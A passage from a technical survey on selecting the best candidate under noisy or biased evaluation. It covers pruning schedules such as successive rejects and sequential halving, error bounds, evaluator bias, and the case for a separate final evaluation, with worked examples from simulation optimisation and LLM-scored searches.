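The proof takes any fixed-confidence method that stops within A × ln(1/δ) + C trials with probability at least 1 − δ, and converts it to work with a fixed budget of B trials. If the tester knew A and C, they could choose δ so that this bound equals B, run the method, and accept its answer. The method would run out of trials with probability at most δ and return a wrong answer with probability at most δ, so the total probability of error would be at most 2δ.

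But A and C depend on the unknown gaps. The conversion therefore divides the budget into equal stages and tries a different δ in each. It begins with an extremely strict δ and takes its square root at every new stage. A run that doesn't finish within its stage is cut off, and the first run that finishes provides the answer. With a budget of 40,960 trials for five candidates, one recommended setting gives 13 stages of 3,150 trials, with δ rising from e⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶ through e⁻²⁰⁴⁸ and so on to e⁻¹. The strict stages will probably fail, but the tester doesn't need to know in advance which δ the budget can support. With this setting, the error probability is at most

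3 × exp( −B / (4K + 4A × log₂(B/K)) ).

This guarantee is weak in practice. In the five-candidate example, even an ideal method with A = 839 and a negligible C would need about 211,000 trials to bring the bound down to 5%. By Hoeffding's inequality, giving the candidates equal turns achieves the same guarantee with about 6,000. The stages also share no results, which Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge makes the conversion less practical for small problems. Their analysis doesn't cover Track-and-Stop, whose guarantee holds only in the limit.

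The conversion is more useful where fixed-confidence theory is more developed, for example when candidates differ in noise. In one such case, it reduces the number of trials guaranteed to be enough from the order of K⁹ to K⁷, ignoring logarithms. In a simulation with 32 candidates of unequal noise, the converted method made fewer errors than two standard pruning methods at every budget except the smallest, 1,000 trials.

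### Correct selection and good selection

All these results concern finding the single best candidate. If two candidates tie for best, the smallest gap is zero and H is infinite. LUCB then never stops as long as its confidence intervals contain the true scores. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) adapts Track-and-Stop to ties, but the method requires knowing how many candidates are tied.

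Simulation researchers avoid the problem with a tolerance d. Bechhofer's guarantee, known as correct selection, is that the best candidate will be chosen with high probability, but it applies only when that candidate leads by at least d. Good selection applies however small the lead, and requires the chosen candidate to be less than d below the best with the same probability.

Good selection is the stronger guarantee, because when the best candidate leads by d or more, it is the only good one, so a good selection must pick it. The tester can't check whether the lead is that large. *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures* (Eckman and Henderson, 2018) notes that small leads are likely when there are many candidates, or when the candidates come from a search, which tends to return several similar ones.

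They construct a procedure that guarantees correct selection but not good selection. It chooses the candidate with the highest average if that average is clearly ahead, but if the top two averages are close, it picks one of the other candidates at random. It therefore usually chooses the best candidate when that candidate has a large enough lead, but with two nearly equal good candidates and three poor ones, it usually picks a poor one. No sensible tester would use such a rule, and Bechhofer's procedure does provide good selection. It can choose a bad candidate only if that candidate's average exceeds the best candidate's, and the number of trials already makes this unlikely.

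Bandit researchers call good selection a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (2023) recommends good selection for problems with very many candidates, where finding the single best may be prohibitively hard. Good selection also works with a fixed budget. Because no method is universally best, *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves an explicit error bound for good selection, using a method similar to successive rejects. *Box Thirding* (2026) describes bounds on the probability that the regret exceeds ε for a given budget. If such a bound holds for every ε, integrating it over ε also bounds the expected simple regret.

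A guarantee of good selection still doesn't limit how bad the choice can be when the guarantee fails. Eckman and Henderson consider a limit on expected regret a stronger goal, though harder to interpret. Such a limit implies good selection by Markov's inequality. If the expected regret is at most 0.005, the chance of choosing a candidate 0.1 or more below the best is at most 5%.

Allowing a tolerance d can save many trials. In the five-candidate example, about 95% of the trials in the best division go to the top two candidates, which differ by only 0.05. A tester who would accept either can let LUCB stop as soon as the leader's lower bound plus d exceeds the rival's upper bound. With d = 0.1, a typical run then takes about 2,100 trials instead of 17,000.

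## How do pruning stages save evaluations, and when do they discard the best candidate?

Pruning saves evaluations by dropping weak candidates early, so that the remaining trials go to the others. It can discard the best candidate when a cut comes after few trials and many rivals are close, or when the scores have a bias that more trials don't remove. A candidate dropped after an unlucky start can't recover, because it gets no further trials.

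Interval pruning drops a candidate only when its upper confidence bound falls below another candidate's lower bound. This makes wrong cuts unlikely, but the test may run for a very long time. Rank pruning drops the lowest scorers at set times, however close the scores are. It always stays within its budget, but it makes some cuts on weak evidence.

### Interval pruning

The basic method is successive elimination:

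1. Give every remaining candidate one trial.
2. Update the confidence intervals.
3. Drop every candidate whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound.
4. Stop if one candidate is left. Otherwise return to step 1.

If every interval contains its candidate's true mean, the best candidate always survives. Its upper bound is at least its true mean, which is at least any rival's true mean and therefore at least that rival's lower bound. As with LUCB, the intervals must contain the true means at all sample sizes simultaneously.

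The limit that Jamieson and Nowak prove is also the same, so a candidate is eliminated by the time its radius has shrunk to a quarter of its gap. In a typical run, it is eliminated when the radius reaches half the gap. With the five candidates, radius and δ from the previous section, the three weak candidates drop out after about 500 trials each, and the top two need about 8,400 each. The total is roughly 18,000 trials, against 42,000 if the tester kept all five to the end. LUCB needs about 17,000, so choosing trials one pair at a time saves little here. Successive elimination also has the practical advantage that all the trials in a round can run at once.

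A test with a high probability of choosing correctly may still never end. *Fixing the Loose Brake* (2024) proves that successive elimination can have a fixed, positive probability of never stopping. Suppose two candidates have the same true mean, second to the best, and unlucky early scores eliminate the best. The confidence intervals of the remaining two may then overlap forever. The paper's alternative runs halving, described below, with larger and larger budgets, which makes very long runs exponentially unlikely.

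Machine learning researchers call interval pruning "racing". Maron and Moore introduced Hoeffding races in 1993 to choose among prediction models. Mnih and colleagues followed in 2008 with Bernstein races, which use an interval radius based on the variance of the scores, so they can drop candidates with steady scores sooner.

Interval methods are also used in evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly keeps the best members of a population (the elite) and makes altered copies of them. If the scores are noisy, a newcomer with a lucky score can replace a better member. *LUCIE* (Lecarpentier, Templier and colleagues, 2022) adapts LUCB to this problem. It tests each newcomer once and provisionally puts the members with the highest averages in the elite. It then repeatedly tests the elite member with the lowest lower bound and the non-elite member with the highest upper bound, stopping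 when that upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above that lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every member of the chosen elite is then at most ε worse than the weakest member of the true elite. LUCIE keeps survivors' earlier results, so their intervals narrow from one generation to the next.

Lecarpentier and colleagues compared LUCIE with a plain evolutionary search and with one that tested every newcomer ten times. The plain search was fastest without noise, but LUCIE did best with medium or heavy noise. LUCIE's guarantee probably contributed little to this advantage. After five trials, the radius of its confidence interval is larger than the whole range of scores, and the experiments allowed at most 120 evaluations for a population of 24, or 104 for one of 20, so the limit must usually have ended testing long before the intervals separated. The gains more likely came from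 testing the borderline cases and keeping old results.

### Rank pruning

When the budget is too small for intervals to separate, the tester can fix the cuts in advance. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed successive rejects, which drops one candidate at a time. With K candidates and T trials, it has K − 1 phases. In phase k:

1. Test every remaining candidate until each has had n_k trials in total.
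2. Drop the one with the lowest average over all its trials.

The last candidate left is the choice. The schedule is

n_k = (T − K) / ( L × (K + 1 − k) ), rounded up, where L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).

The error probability is at most

(K(K − 1)/2) × exp( −(T − K) / (L × H₂) ).

Here H₂ is closely related to the hardness H. It is the largest value, over all candidates, of a candidate's rank i (counting from the best) divided by the square of its gap.

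The proof uses the fact that only k − 1 candidates have been dropped before phase k, so at least one of the k worst remains. The tester can drop the best candidate in that phase only if its average score is no higher than this weaker candidate's. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of that, and the schedule gives each phase enough trials to keep the bound small. The factor L grows like ln K, and Carpentier and Locatelli showed that this growth is unavoidable in general.

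Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced sequential halving, which makes fewer and larger cuts:

1. Divide the budget equally among log₂K rounds.
2. In each round, divide that round's trials equally among the remaining candidates.
3. Keep the half with the higher averages.
4. Choose the candidate that wins the last round.

The original version ranks candidates only by the current round's results, while successive rejects uses all results so far. Ignoring earlier rounds wastes data, but it also prevents lucky early scores from helping a survivor in later rounds.

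### Sixteen candidates and 640 trials

With 16 candidates and 640 trials, sequential halving has four rounds of 160 trials. Each remaining candidate gets 10 trials in round one, then 20, 40 and 80. In this example, the candidates are game programs, and the best has a true win rate of 0.60 while the other 15 each have 0.50. In the table, a coin toss breaks ties.

| Round | Programs | Games each | Best scores below a given rival | Best is cut, if still in | Best is cut, share of all runs |
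|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 33% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 26% | 21% | 15% |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 18% | 14% | 8% |
| 4 | 2 | 80 | 10% | 10% | 5% |

The best program wins the whole contest in only 44% of runs, and about half of the failures happen in round one. After ten games, a lead of 0.1 is less than half the typical noise in the difference between two programs' averages. The best program only has to finish in the top half to survive the round, but with 15 rivals this close, eight or more often finish ahead of it.

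Moving games from the late rounds to the early ones doesn't help here. When each program plays about 16, 22, 31 and 44 games in successive rounds, the best program survives the first round more often but is eliminated more often in later rounds, and it wins in about 43% of runs.

If only one rival is 0.1 behind and the other 14 have a win rate of 0.20, the first three rounds together eliminate the best program in only about 1% of runs. Most of the risk is in the final, where the best program still loses 10% of the time. A comparison with equal turns shows that pruning is also much more useful in this case.

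| | One close rival | Fifteen close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Error with 640 games, halving | 11% | 56% |
| Error with 640 games, equal turns | 18% | 66% |
| Games for a 5% error, halving | 1,100 | 5,200 |
| Games for a 5% error, equal turns | 2,100 | 5,200 |

With one close rival, halving needs about half as many games as equal turns, because it stops testing the 14 weak programs early. With 15 close rivals, halving has an advantage at 640 games, but that advantage is gone by the time the error is down to 5%. All the programs are worth testing further in this case, and the first cut comes too soon to tell them apart reliably. Interval pruning also saves nothing here. A typical run would need about 37,000 games, and all 15 rivals would stay in until near the end.

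The proven limits are far more cautious. For sequential halving, Karnin and colleagues showed that the error probability is at most

3 × log₂K × exp( −T / (8 × H₂ × log₂K) ).

With 15 close rivals H₂ is 1,600, and the formula promises a 5% error only at about 281,000 games, over 50 times what the method needs. The bound for successive rejects promises it at about 36,000. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) gives a bound for halving that also covers ties. The probability of choosing a candidate more than ε below the best is at most

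3 × log₂K × exp( −ε²T / (32 × K × log₂K) ).

In the proof, the first round can lose up to ε/4 in quality, and each later round can lose up to three quarters of the previous round's allowance, so the total loss stays below ε. The largest allowance goes to the first round, where the averages are least reliable.

### When to make the cuts

Successive rejects is safer at the first cut because it drops one candidate instead of half. In the example with 15 close rivals, it tests each program 14 times and then drops the lowest scorer. The best program is dropped at this first cut in about 1% of runs.

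*Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (Khair and Komiyama, 2026) improves the schedule. A stage discards the best candidate only if that candidate scores below every remaining rival, which is very unlikely in a large field. The original analysis compares the best candidate with one weak rival at a time, so its schedule gives early cuts more trials than they need. When s candidates remain, the new schedule makes the number of trials per candidate proportional to 2s/(s − 1)².

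| Method, 16 candidates and 640 trials | Trials each before the first cut | Dropped at the first cut | Trials each for the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive rejects | 14 | 1 | 109 |
| Khair and Komiyama's schedule | 7 | 1 | 181 |
| Sequential halving | 10 | 8 | 150 (the last 80 decide) |

For normal scores with equal variance, Khair and Komiyama measured how fast the error falls on the worst problem of a given hardness as the budget grows. Their schedule achieves at least 11/12 of the best rate possible for any adaptive method, while the original schedule's rate falls to a quarter of that best rate as the number of candidates grows. Fixed cuts come surprisingly close to the optimum, although this result concerns worst cases and very large budgets.

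They also ran both schedules 10,000 times on each of 12 test problems. The new schedule was clearly better on nine and clearly worse on one, with no clear difference on the other two. On a problem built from film ratings, it reduced the error from 24.9% to 18.3%. On the problem where it did worse, it raised the error from 5.0% to 15.9%. In that problem, it gave each of the 40 candidates 27 trials before the first cut, compared with 53 under the original schedule, and gave the last two candidates 2,023 trials each instead of 1,054. With an ordinary budget, early cuts can still discard the best candidate, even though the asymptotic theory favours late trials.

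Another way to reduce the risk is to use the scores to decide when to drop the next candidate. Wang and colleagues did this in Continuous Rejects and proved a lower error limit for it than for successive rejects. When some candidates have much noisier scores than others, *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) divides the trials in each halving round according to the variances instead of equally.

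A tester can also stop testing a candidate without ruling it out. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) describes a halving variant in which eliminated candidates get no more trials but can still be the final recommendation. Keeping them eligible helps if the survivors turn out to be worse than they first looked. The tester then has to compare candidates with very different numbers of trials, and must again choose between averages, lower bounds and posterior means. The plain averages also tend to be too low, as is usual under adaptive testing. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves this for sequential halving, both over all runs and over those in which the candidate isn't chosen.

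### When the evaluator is biased

In the cases so far, enough trials would always reveal the best candidate, but they may not if the evaluator systematically favours some candidates. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in searches where a language model scores possible next steps and the program abandons those with low scores. It assumes that each candidate's expected score can differ from its true value by up to a fixed amount, called η here. Averaging more scores doesn't reduce this approximation error.

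To be safe, interval pruning must widen every radius by η. The bias then costs the tester twice. It can make the best candidate look η worse and a rival η better, which narrows the observed gap by 2η. The wider intervals demand another 2η of separation before the tester may drop the rival. If the true gap is Δ, only

Δ − 4η

is left to overcome the noise. With a gap of 0.20 and η = 0.03, the usable gap is 0.08, so the tester needs about six times as many trials as without bias. With a gap of 0.10, the rule may never drop the rival.

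| True gap between two candidates | What repeated scoring can achieve |
|---|---|
| Up to 2η | In the worst case, nothing |
| Between 2η and 4η | It may show which is better, but the interval rule may never drop the worse one |
| Above 4η | The interval rule eventually drops the worse one |

A short example proves the impossibility in the first row. Let A be worth 0.60 and B 0.50, with η = 0.05. If the evaluator underrates A by 0.05 and overrates B by 0.05, both average 0.55. If B is instead worth 0.60 and A 0.50, and the biases are reversed, both again average 0.55. The scores look the same in either case, so the tester can't determine which candidate is better, however many scores they collect.

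A lead can therefore be large enough to rank candidates but too small to justify deleting one. With η = 0.03, a lead of 0.02 over thousands of trials is a good reason to explore A before B, or to choose A if the search must end now. After so many trials, choosing the highest average loses at most slightly more than 2η, or 0.06. But B could still be better, since bias alone can produce a lead of up to 0.06. If the program keeps B, it can return to it after exploring A and find candidates that B might have led to, which deletion would rule out.

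Qian and colleagues tested how persistent such errors are on 24 route-planning problems with 50 cities each, for which they had computed the shortest tours exactly. At selected points on each tour, a language model scored eight possible next cities. At some of these points, called conflict points, the best next city was not the nearest one.

| Best next city dropped when the search keeps | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
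|---|---|---|
| Ordinary points, 1 scoring | 54.2% | 27.1% |
| Ordinary points, 16 scorings | 52.1% | 24.0% |
| Conflict points, 1 scoring | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Conflict points, 16 scorings | 64.4% | 39.1% |

Repeated scoring barely helped. At conflict points, it reduced the best city's average deficit to the top scorer from 20.5 to 12.3 points, but the city's average rank stayed at 5.11. The errors also accumulated along the route. With four of eight cities kept, pruning discarded the best one at one or more of the inspected conflict points in all 24 problems.

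A random choice would drop the best city 50% of the time when keeping four of eight, and 25% when keeping six. The evaluator therefore did about as well as random choice at ordinary points and worse at conflict points. The experiment shows that averaging can't fix a score with almost no useful information, but it is weaker evidence about a decent evaluator with a small bias.

Qian and colleagues' practical method sets a pruning threshold from practice tasks, without estimating η. It runs the search on these tasks without the filter, then checks which steps were workable, meaning they could have led to a solution. For each task, it records the largest gap in score between the leader and the highest-scoring workable step at any decision point. With 60 tasks, the threshold is the 58th smallest of these gaps. Later searches drop only candidates that trail the leader by more than the threshold.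 If a new task resembles the practice tasks, there is at least a 95% probability that this rule would keep a workable step at every decision point of the unfiltered search where one existed. The guarantee doesn't cover new decision points that arise because the filter changed the search.

One of their examples is a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. The evaluator gives three possible first steps 82, 80 and 76 points, and only the step that scored 76 (8 ÷ 8 = 1) can lead to 24. Keeping only the top two steps discards the solution, but keeping every step within a set margin of the top score preserves it if the margin is at least 6 points.

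Qian and colleagues tested the filter on arithmetic puzzles, block-stacking plans and tool use, with five search programs and budgets of 100 to 500 requests to the model. On average, it saved 6% to 9% of the requests. Success scores rose by 1.1 points at 100 requests and 0.8 at 200, but did not clearly change at 300 or 500. With a different language model as evaluator, the savings were similar, but the effect on success ranged from +0.1 to −0.6 points.

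The search program ToolTree originally kept a fixed number of top scorers. Replacing that cut with the threshold based on score differences raised its success score by an average of 4.4 points and used 19% fewer requests on tasks that ended within the budget. But at 100 requests, the version with the threshold solved 3 percentage points fewer of the arithmetic puzzles. The threshold thus seems better than keeping a fixed number of candidates, though not on every task.

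### When a cheap test ranks the winner last

Testing candidates on too few tasks can also cause bias. In *AutoQResearch* (Sharma and Lau, 2026), a language model proposes ways of configuring quantum algorithms for optimisation problems. Each proposal is first tested on two problem instances, and only the strongest are then tested on five. The table shows two of these rounds, for graphs with 16 and 32 nodes. The score is the average shortfall from the best possible solution, so lower is better, and an invalid solution counts as a shortfall of 1.

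| Graph size | Candidate | Cheap test | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nodes | A | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 16 nodes | B | 0.063 | 0.250 |
| 16 nodes | C | 0.604 | 0.581 |
| 32 nodes | D | 0.225 | 0.292 |
| 32 nodes | E | 0.325 | 0.450 |
| 32 nodes | F | 0.667 | 0.247 |

At 16 nodes, the candidate with a perfect score on the preliminary test was clearly worse than B on the full test. At 32 nodes, the preliminary test ranked the eventual winner last. Sharma and Lau conclude that it is essential to run a full test before choosing a candidate.

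Six candidates are too few to show how often such reversals happen. A small test that gave no information would rank the eventual winner last of three a third of the time. F's lead over D is also small for a test on five instances, so a larger test might reverse it again. The drop from a perfect score to 0.400 is harder to dismiss. Repeating the small test on the same two instances could average out random variation between runs, but it wouldn't show how A performs on other graphs. F survived because Sharma and Lau promoted three candidates at 32 nodes instead of only the leader.

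## Why separate the search from the final choice?

A separate final evaluation can correct an error that more search trials cannot remove. A search may have to score thousands of candidates, so it usually relies on a proxy that takes fewer resources than the real test. The proxy may be a small set of sample tasks, a simplified simulation or a language model that acts as judge. Its scores contain the approximation error η from the previous section as well as noise. The final evaluation runs the real test on only a few finalists.

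### A well-tested candidate with the wrong score

Suppose candidate A has a true mean of 0.70 but a long-run average of 0.78 on the proxy. Candidate B has a true mean of 0.75 and the same long-run average on the proxy. The search has run 400 trials of A and 100 of B, and each sample mean equals that candidate's long-run proxy average. The tester subtracts two standard errors from each sample mean.

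| Candidate | True mean | Search trials | Search average | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 400 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.75 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

The LCB rule picks A, the worse candidate. Choosing the highest average would also select A, but the penalty more than doubles A's lead, from 0.03 to about 0.075. More trials would only make the tester more confident in the wrong choice, because A would still lead by 0.78 to 0.75 after unlimited trials of both. Many searches also give extra trials to candidates that score well, so candidates whose proxy scores are too high tend to get the smallest penalties.

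The regret proof for the LCB rule shows where the error enters. If the proxy is off by at most η, each sample mean lies within b_i + η of the true mean instead of within b_i. The same four steps then give

μ_\* − μ_w ≤ 2b_\* + 2η.

More trials of the best candidate shrink only the first term. Subtracting η from every lower bound doesn't help either, because it leaves their order unchanged. To correct the order, the tester would have to know which candidates the proxy overrates.

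A search can also reach the highest score its proxy can give. In one experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, a program searched for better AI writers of scientific papers, and a single AI reviewer scored them throughout the run. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although it was right only 78% of the time on papers with known human decisions, half of which were rejections. A later writer couldn't have scored higher, even if its papers were better.

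### What a second stage repairs

Suppose the search has run so many trials that noise is negligible, so that each search score s_i is within η of the true mean μ_i. (With fewer trials, the tester adds the confidence radius to η.) If the tester simply keeps the top scorer w, then

μ_w ≥ s_w − η ≥ s_\* − η ≥ μ_\* − 2η.

The loss is at most 2η, which is the limit from *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* mentioned earlier.

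A second stage changes the procedure as follows:

1. Find the highest search score.
2. Keep every candidate whose search score is within 2η of it.
3. Test these finalists afresh on the real task, until each new average is within ε of the true mean.
4. Choose the finalist with the highest new average.

Step 2 always keeps the best candidate. Its search score is at least μ_\* − η, and no other candidate can score above μ_\* + η, so its score is at most 2η below the highest. In step 4, the inequality above applies again with ε in place of η, so the loss is at most 2ε. This bound no longer depends on the approximation error, so the tester can make the loss as small as the budget for final trials allows.

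In the example, η is 0.08 and B trails A by 0.03, so both become finalists. On the real test, B has the higher average about 65% of the time after 25 trials each, 79% after 100 and 94% after 400.

A larger η sends more candidates to the second stage, which then requires more computation. Suppose 100 search scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the highest is 0.125 above the average. With η = 0.03, about 10 candidates are within 2η of the top. With η = 0.08, about 75 are, so the search eliminates only about 25. In Sharma and Lau's quantum experiments, the preliminary and full tests of the same candidate differed by as much as 0.42. A margin of twice that would have kept all six candidates in the two rounds described earlier.

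### Keeping a fixed number of finalists

A tester rarely knows η, and often sends a fixed number of top scorers to the final evaluation instead. If the best candidate is among them, the loss is again at most 2ε. If it isn't, every finalist had a search score at least as high as the best candidate's, so each is at most 2η below the best. The loss is therefore at most the larger of 2η and 2ε.

When η is larger than ε, this worst case is no better than that of a single stage. The final evaluation still helps on average, because it re-ranks finalists that the proxy ranked wrongly. When ε is larger, a short, noisy final evaluation can do harm by replacing a good search winner with a finalist up to 2ε below the best.

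The two errors can add up when the tester picks finalists in some other way, for example by taking the top scorer from each region of the search space. Suppose search scores are off by at most η = 0.04 and final scores by at most ε = 0.02. The best candidate, with a true mean of 0.80, gets a search score of 0.76. A neighbour with a true mean of 0.72 also gets 0.76 and wins the tie, so it becomes the finalist for their region. In the final, this neighbour scores 0.70. A finalist from another region, with a true mean of 0.68, also scores 0.70 and wins the tie. The loss is 0.12, or 2η + 2ε.

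*Screening Simulated Systems for Optimization* (Zhao, Eckman and Gatica, 2023) gives a similar sum for tests whose only error is noise. If the first stage keeps at least one candidate within d₁ of the best, and the second stage chooses a finalist within d₂ of the best finalist, the choice is within d₁ + d₂ of the best overall. The tester can divide a total tolerance between the stages in any proportion. For 100 candidates with true means of 1, 2, 3, …, 100 and a total tolerance of 5.5, Zhao and colleagues needed the fewest trials when d₁ was zero. It also helped to give the first stage the smaller share of the allowed error probability. They found this somewhat surprising, and it comes from a single test problem, but it agrees with the argument for the 2η margin, which is that the search should keep the best candidate and leave fine distinctions to the final evaluation.

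### What the final test must not share with the search

The proof fails if the final test has the same bias as the proxy. Another 10,000 trials of A and B on the proxy would again give about 0.78 and 0.75. A bias that affects all finalists equally is harmless because it doesn't change their order.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* describes a search that developed AI programs for writing mathematical proofs, along with an AI grader that scored them. Three AI graders then marked the winning program's proofs for 20 olympiad problems, and its mean score was higher than that of an existing baseline program. But one of the three was the grader developed in the same search. The other two gave the new program 4.03 points out of 7 and the baseline 4.08. That difference is too small to show that the baseline is better, but the new program's lead depended entirely on the grader from its own search.

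The tester should also leave the search scores out of the final average. Suppose A and B each get 400 fresh trials and score exactly their true means, so that B leads by 0.05. If the tester pools these trials with the search trials, A's average becomes 0.74 and B's stays at 0.75, which cuts B's lead to 0.01. If someone resumes the search after seeing the final results, the final tasks have become part of the search, and the next final evaluation needs new tasks.

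The case for discarding the search data is weaker when the search and the final evaluation use the same accurate test. The search trials cost money and contain information about the finalists. Simulation researchers have studied this trade-off for more than 20 years.

### Cleaning up after a simulation search

A typical simulation search tries hundreds of designs but runs each one only a few times. Boesel, Nelson and Kim (2003), in *Using Ranking and Selection to “Clean Up” after Simulation Optimization*, developed procedures that return, with a stated probability, the best design the search visited or one close to it. The procedures use the existing data to screen out the clearly inferior designs, then run new simulations to choose among the rest.

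*Adaptively Choosing the Best Procedure for Selecting the Best System* (Boesel, 2000) sets out the steps for k designs with n₀ search runs each. S_i² is the sample variance of design i, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting.

1. For every pair of designs, calculate the margin W_ij = t × √((S_i² + S_j²)/n₀), where t is a constant from Student's t distribution.
2. Drop design i if its average is more than W_ij below the average of any other design j.
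3. For each survivor, set the total number of runs to N_i = (hS_i/d)², rounded up, or to n₀ if that is larger.
4. Run the N_i − n₀ additional simulations.
5. Choose the survivor with the highest average over all its runs, including those from the search.

The formula in step 3 gives noisier designs more runs. The constant h, which comes from a 1978 procedure by Rinott, rises with the confidence level and the number of designs. Because step 5 reuses the search data, h has to be calculated for all k designs, including those already dropped. As Zhao and colleagues explain, designs that survive screening tend to have averages above their true means, so their search data aren't independent of their survival.

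Boesel also describes a version that discards the search data after screening and starts again with the survivors, so h is based only on the number of survivors. Covering fewer candidates also saves trials with Hoeffding's radius. If 10 finalists remain from 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, covering all 1,000 takes 77% more trials per finalist than covering only the 10 with a radius of the same width.

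In the following simulations, the true means were evenly spaced at intervals of d, the variance was 5d², and each design had 10 search runs. The averages include those 10 runs.

| Number of designs | Survive screening | Runs per design, reusing search data | Runs per design, starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| 10 | 76% | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| 25 | 37% | 72.6 | 52.9 |
| 100 | 11% | 37.1 | 23.8 |
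| 500 | 3% | 17.5 | 13.6 |

With 500 designs, the fresh start needs about 1,800 new runs and the version that reuses data needs about 3,750. With five designs, nearly all survive the screening, and reuse needs fewer runs. The same tends to be true when many designs are almost equally good, since screening then removes few of them. After the screening, a tester can pick whichever version seems likely to need fewer runs. Boesel proves that choosing this late raises the guaranteed limit on the error probability from 5% to 7.5%, but actual errors barely increased in the simulations.

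Reusing search data causes a subtler problem when earlier results determine which designs the search tries next, because the list of designs then depends on the noise in those results. *Challenges in Applying Ranking and Selection after Search* (Eckman and Henderson, 2016) shows the danger with a search designed to exploit it. Whenever the truly best design so far also has the highest average, the search adds a design that is better by d. Otherwise, it adds one that is worse by d. The search therefore tends to stop improving when the best design has had unlucky scores, and the best design in the final set often doesn't have the highest average.

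Eckman and Henderson applied four procedures to the output of this search, with 10 to 1,000 designs, and aimed for correct results 95% of the time. For the two screening procedures, a result was correct if the best design survived.

| Procedure | Purpose | Lowest rate of correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Bechhofer | Selection | 75% |
| Rinott | Selection | 97% |
| Modified Gupta | Screening | 50% |
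| Screen-to-the-Best | Screening | 95.5% |

Unlike this search, no real search knows the true means, but Eckman and Henderson say that particular combinations of problem and search would behave in exactly the same way. The procedures that met the target assume unknown, unequal variances and, at least in these tests, are conservative enough to offset the harm from reusing search data. *Reusing Search Data in Ranking and Selection* (2018) concludes that the guarantees of established procedures that reuse search data are in doubt. Fresh data avoid the problem because the new runs don't depend on what the search did.

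### Industrial Strength COMPASS

Xu, Nelson and Hong (2010), in *Industrial Strength COMPASS*, built the clean-up procedure into a complete optimisation program. It handles designs described by whole numbers, such as staffing levels or stock quantities, and works in three phases:

1. **Global phase.** A genetic algorithm starts with at least 50 random designs, which gives a chance of over 90% that one of them is among the best 5%. It breeds new designs and groups them into clusters around the good ones. The phase ends when only one cluster remains, when one is clearly better than the rest, when three generations bring no improvement, or when an optional budget runs out.
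2. **Local phase.** The COMPASS algorithm takes one cluster at a time. It samples from the area that is at least as close to the current top scorer as to any other design tried so far. This area shrinks until it contains a single design, which a statistical test then compares with its immediate neighbours. If a neighbour is better, the search goes on.
3. **Clean-up phase.** The program screens the local winners with the existing data, runs more simulations to choose among the survivors, and estimates the chosen design's value to within a margin set by the user.

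One test problem was to choose how much of each of six products a retailer should stock, with about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ possible combinations. Xu and colleagues ran their program ten times and compared it with OptQuest, a widely used commercial program, under two settings. They simulated each chosen combination another 10,000 times to estimate its true value almost exactly. Higher values are better.

| Program | Reported value | True value | Overstatement |
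|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Strength COMPASS | 1,889 | 1,872 | 16 |
| OptQuest, default setting | 1,941 | 1,864 | 76 |
| OptQuest, adaptive setting | 1,950 | 1,869 | 81 |

Ranking by reported values would put Industrial Strength COMPASS last, although its designs were slightly the best. The designs differed by less than half a percent, so its clearest advantage was that it reported their values more accurately. Xu and colleagues didn't use OptQuest's optional final comparison of its top three designs, so the experiment doesn't show how OptQuest would do with it.

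The clean-up phase didn't remove the winner's curse completely. All ten of its estimates were too high, by 6 to 24 points, whereas an unbiased estimate would be too high only about half the time. Reusing the search data probably explains much of this, since the final averages still include the lucky runs that helped the designs win. One estimate fell outside the 20-point margin that the program guaranteed with high confidence.

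A final stage also can't choose a design that the search never found. On a problem with three good designs close together, Industrial Strength COMPASS often stopped at or near one that wasn't the best of the three, and OptQuest's adaptive setting did clearly better.

### Evolving web pages

*Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2018) added a final stage to the evolutionary design of web pages. The aim is a high conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy something or register. The experiments used simulated visitors and a page with eight elements, each with two to five options, giving 17,280 possible designs. The average design converted 5.0% of visitors and the best 8.5%.

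In the basic set-up, 20 designs shared 10,000 visits in each generation. With 500 visits each, the standard error for an average design is about one percentage point, so the top scorer among 20 average designs would seem to convert about 6.8%. The version with a final stage stored the top designs of every generation in an archive and, after the last generation, ran successive rejects on the archive with 10,000 further visits. To keep the total at 110,000 visits over ten generations, two of the rival methods got 11,000 visits per generation instead of 10,000.

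Over 500 runs, the version with a final stage chose better designs than its rivals. It used more visits in total at first, for example 60,000 against 55,000 after five generations, but fewer after the tenth generation. Because the archive preserved good designs, the search no longer had to carry them over from one generation to the next and could use all its visits on new ones. Some of the gain may come from this wider search. The simulated visitors behaved identically in both stages, so the experiment showed that a final stage can correct for luck but didn't test whether it can correct a biased proxy.

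The final stage started its counts from zero. *Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* suggests that starting with the counts from the search might make the choice even more reliable. That would save visits, but Eckman and Henderson found that this kind of reuse could break a guarantee.

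## Why give the finalists equal turns, and how many trials do they need?

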